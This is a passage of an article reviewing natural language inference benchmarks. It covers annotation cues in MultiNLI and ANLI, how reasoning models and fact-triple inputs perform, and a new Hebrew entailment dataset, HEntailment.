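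The pattern is more certain than the individual gaps. With about 150 pairs in each group, a gap between two of these percentages has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. Qwen's 25-point gap is clearly larger than that, while DeepSeek's 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. The agreement of all eight models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same pairs.

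Other limits come from how the pairs were made and labeled. The MultiNLI-style pairs have stronger cues than MultiNLI itself, on which the same classifier gets 54.3%. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so losing a few words might affect them differently. Most pairs had only one volunteer's label, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker.

The models' scores on the intact cue-free pairs matter as much as their scores on the damaged pairs. They got 93% to 98% of the intact pairs right, so they can judge whether one sentence follows from another without the usual cues. MultiNLI scores can't show this, because a model that relies on cues may score the same as one that draws the inference. The new pairs are probably easier than MultiNLI's, however, because the researchers dropped every pair whose labels didn't all match.

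### Models that reason before answering

Grok 4.7 didn't fit the pattern on the old datasets. It scored higher on ANLI (77.9%) than on MultiNLI (71.8%), and without nouns it kept 38% on ANLI and 43% on MultiNLI, while most of the other systems kept at least twice as much on MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because this is one model tested on 400 items per task. The margin of error on the MultiNLI score is more than 4 points either way, and the 43% could be too low because it wasn't corrected for answer bias. On the new pairs, Grok's results were like those of the other systems.

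Other models have also done poorly on MultiNLI. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used ChaosNLI to test seven open models that write out their reasoning before answering. They compared the label each model favoured before and after reasoning. Reasoning raised the accuracy of all seven models on the SNLI pairs but lowered the accuracy of five on the MultiNLI pairs. One version of Qwen3 went from 66.8% to 77.8% on SNLI and from 68.8% to 64.4% on MultiNLI.

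A likely explanation is that a model that reasons at length applies a stricter standard than MultiNLI's workers did. If its reasoning produces an unlikely situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false, it may switch its answer from entailment to neutral. ANLI's hypotheses often depend on a date or a sum, where working through the steps is more likely to help. Neither study tested this directly.

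Chen and colleagues also gave each model reasoning written by another model. The source of the reasoning explained 99% of the variation in accuracy between combinations of model and reasoning. How closely a model's probabilities matched the spread of human answers depended mostly on the model itself. On the MultiNLI pairs, the choice of model explained 83% of the variation in the Jensen-Shannon measure, and the reasoning explained under 9%. The reasoning therefore determines which answer the model ranks first, but has little effect on how it divides the remaining probability between the other two.

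### What a list of facts leaves out

Giving a model less than the full text is another way to see what a dataset requires. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) replaced both sentences in each pair with short lists of facts. One language model split each sentence into simple statements, and another turned each statement into triples such as "girl, has property, young", using 28 permitted relations. A program then added background facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. A small Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights, fine-tuned on these lists, predicted the label without seeing the sentences.

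In one example, the premise is that two young girls are playing soccer in a park while their coach watches, and the hypothesis is that the children are outdoors. The premise's triples don't mention children or the outdoors, but the model can connect the premise to the hypothesis because ConceptNet supplies the facts that a girl is a child and that a park is outdoors. The method is meant to let a person check each line of the list and find the one that led to a wrong answer.

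Boufouss and colleagues compared this with the same Qwen model fine-tuned on the ordinary text.

| Test set | Text | Triples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6% | 89.7% | 1.9 |
| ANLI round 1 | 70.4% | 56.5% | 13.9 |
| ANLI round 2 | 57.2% | 46.2% | 11.0 |
| ANLI round 3 | 55.3% | 46.3% | 9.0 |

The gap on SNLI is about as large as the variation between training runs. A list of who is doing what, and where, contains nearly everything that SNLI tests. Even the background facts made no difference on SNLI, where accuracy in the same run was 89.2% with them and 89.5% without them.

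ANLI depends on details that the 28 relations can't express. "Since 1953" and "in 1953" come out as the same triple, comparisons such as "taller than" have no relation of their own, and "X believes that Y" is reduced to Y. These losses matter because so many of ANLI's pairs depend on numbers or dates. Adding some 600,000 training pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER raised the ANLI scores by only 0.6 points on average, which suggests that the problem was the format, not a shortage of examples. But some of the gap comes from faulty extraction. The program that splits sentences got stuck repeating itself on 7% of ANLI's sentences, and the clean-up may have deleted real facts.

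The triples model also roughly matched the published scores of RoBERTa's larger version on ANLI's second and third rounds. The comparison favors the triples model because workers wrote those rounds to fool RoBERTa. The text version of the same small model beat RoBERTa by 8 points on the second round and 11 on the third.

### A benchmark nobody wrote to order

Researchers are still building new inference datasets, especially for languages that have only translations of English ones. In *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) built HEntailment, 173,460 Hebrew pairs, from existing Hebrew datasets for question answering, summarisation and paraphrase. The premises are real Hebrew text. For an entailment, they turned a question and its correct answer into a statement, much as the PASCAL annotators did by hand in 2005, or used a summary or a paraphrase. For a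 contradiction, a program changed a name, a number or an adjective in an entailed hypothesis, and a language model discarded changes that didn't work. For a neutral pair, they took a similar hypothesis from a different document.

HEntailment doesn't require anyone to write a sentence to fit a given label, the step that put so many cues to the label in SNLI and MultiNLI. A model given only the hypothesis got 42.4% on HEntailment and 57.8% on HebNLI, a Hebrew translation of MultiNLI. Chance is 33.3% on both. Keinan and Tsarfaty also left out some kinds of change, such as negating the verb, because a hypothesis-only classifier could detect them.

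Two people and two language models labelled the same 315 test pairs. The table gives their F-measures against the dataset's labels, averaged over the three labels.

| Who labelled the pairs | F-measure |
|---|---|
| Second annotator | 89.0 |
| First annotator | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.8 |

The gap between Gemini and the first annotator is too small to mean much with 315 pairs. Both language models are small, cheap versions, so the scores don't show how the strongest models would do. The annotators and the models all did worst on contradictions, which may reflect the automatic edits more than the difficulty of Hebrew.

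Keinan and Tsarfaty then fine-tuned six open language models on HebNLI and tested them on HEntailment. The three models that were weakest without fine-tuning gained between 1 and 19 points of F-measure, while the three strongest lost 26 to 29 points, mostly on neutral pairs. Bowman and colleagues' network had a similar problem when it was transferred from SNLI to SICK. Workers made up MultiNLI's neutral hypotheses about the premise, while HEntailment's come from other documents, so a model that learned "neutral" from one dataset has probably learned the wrong meaning for the other.
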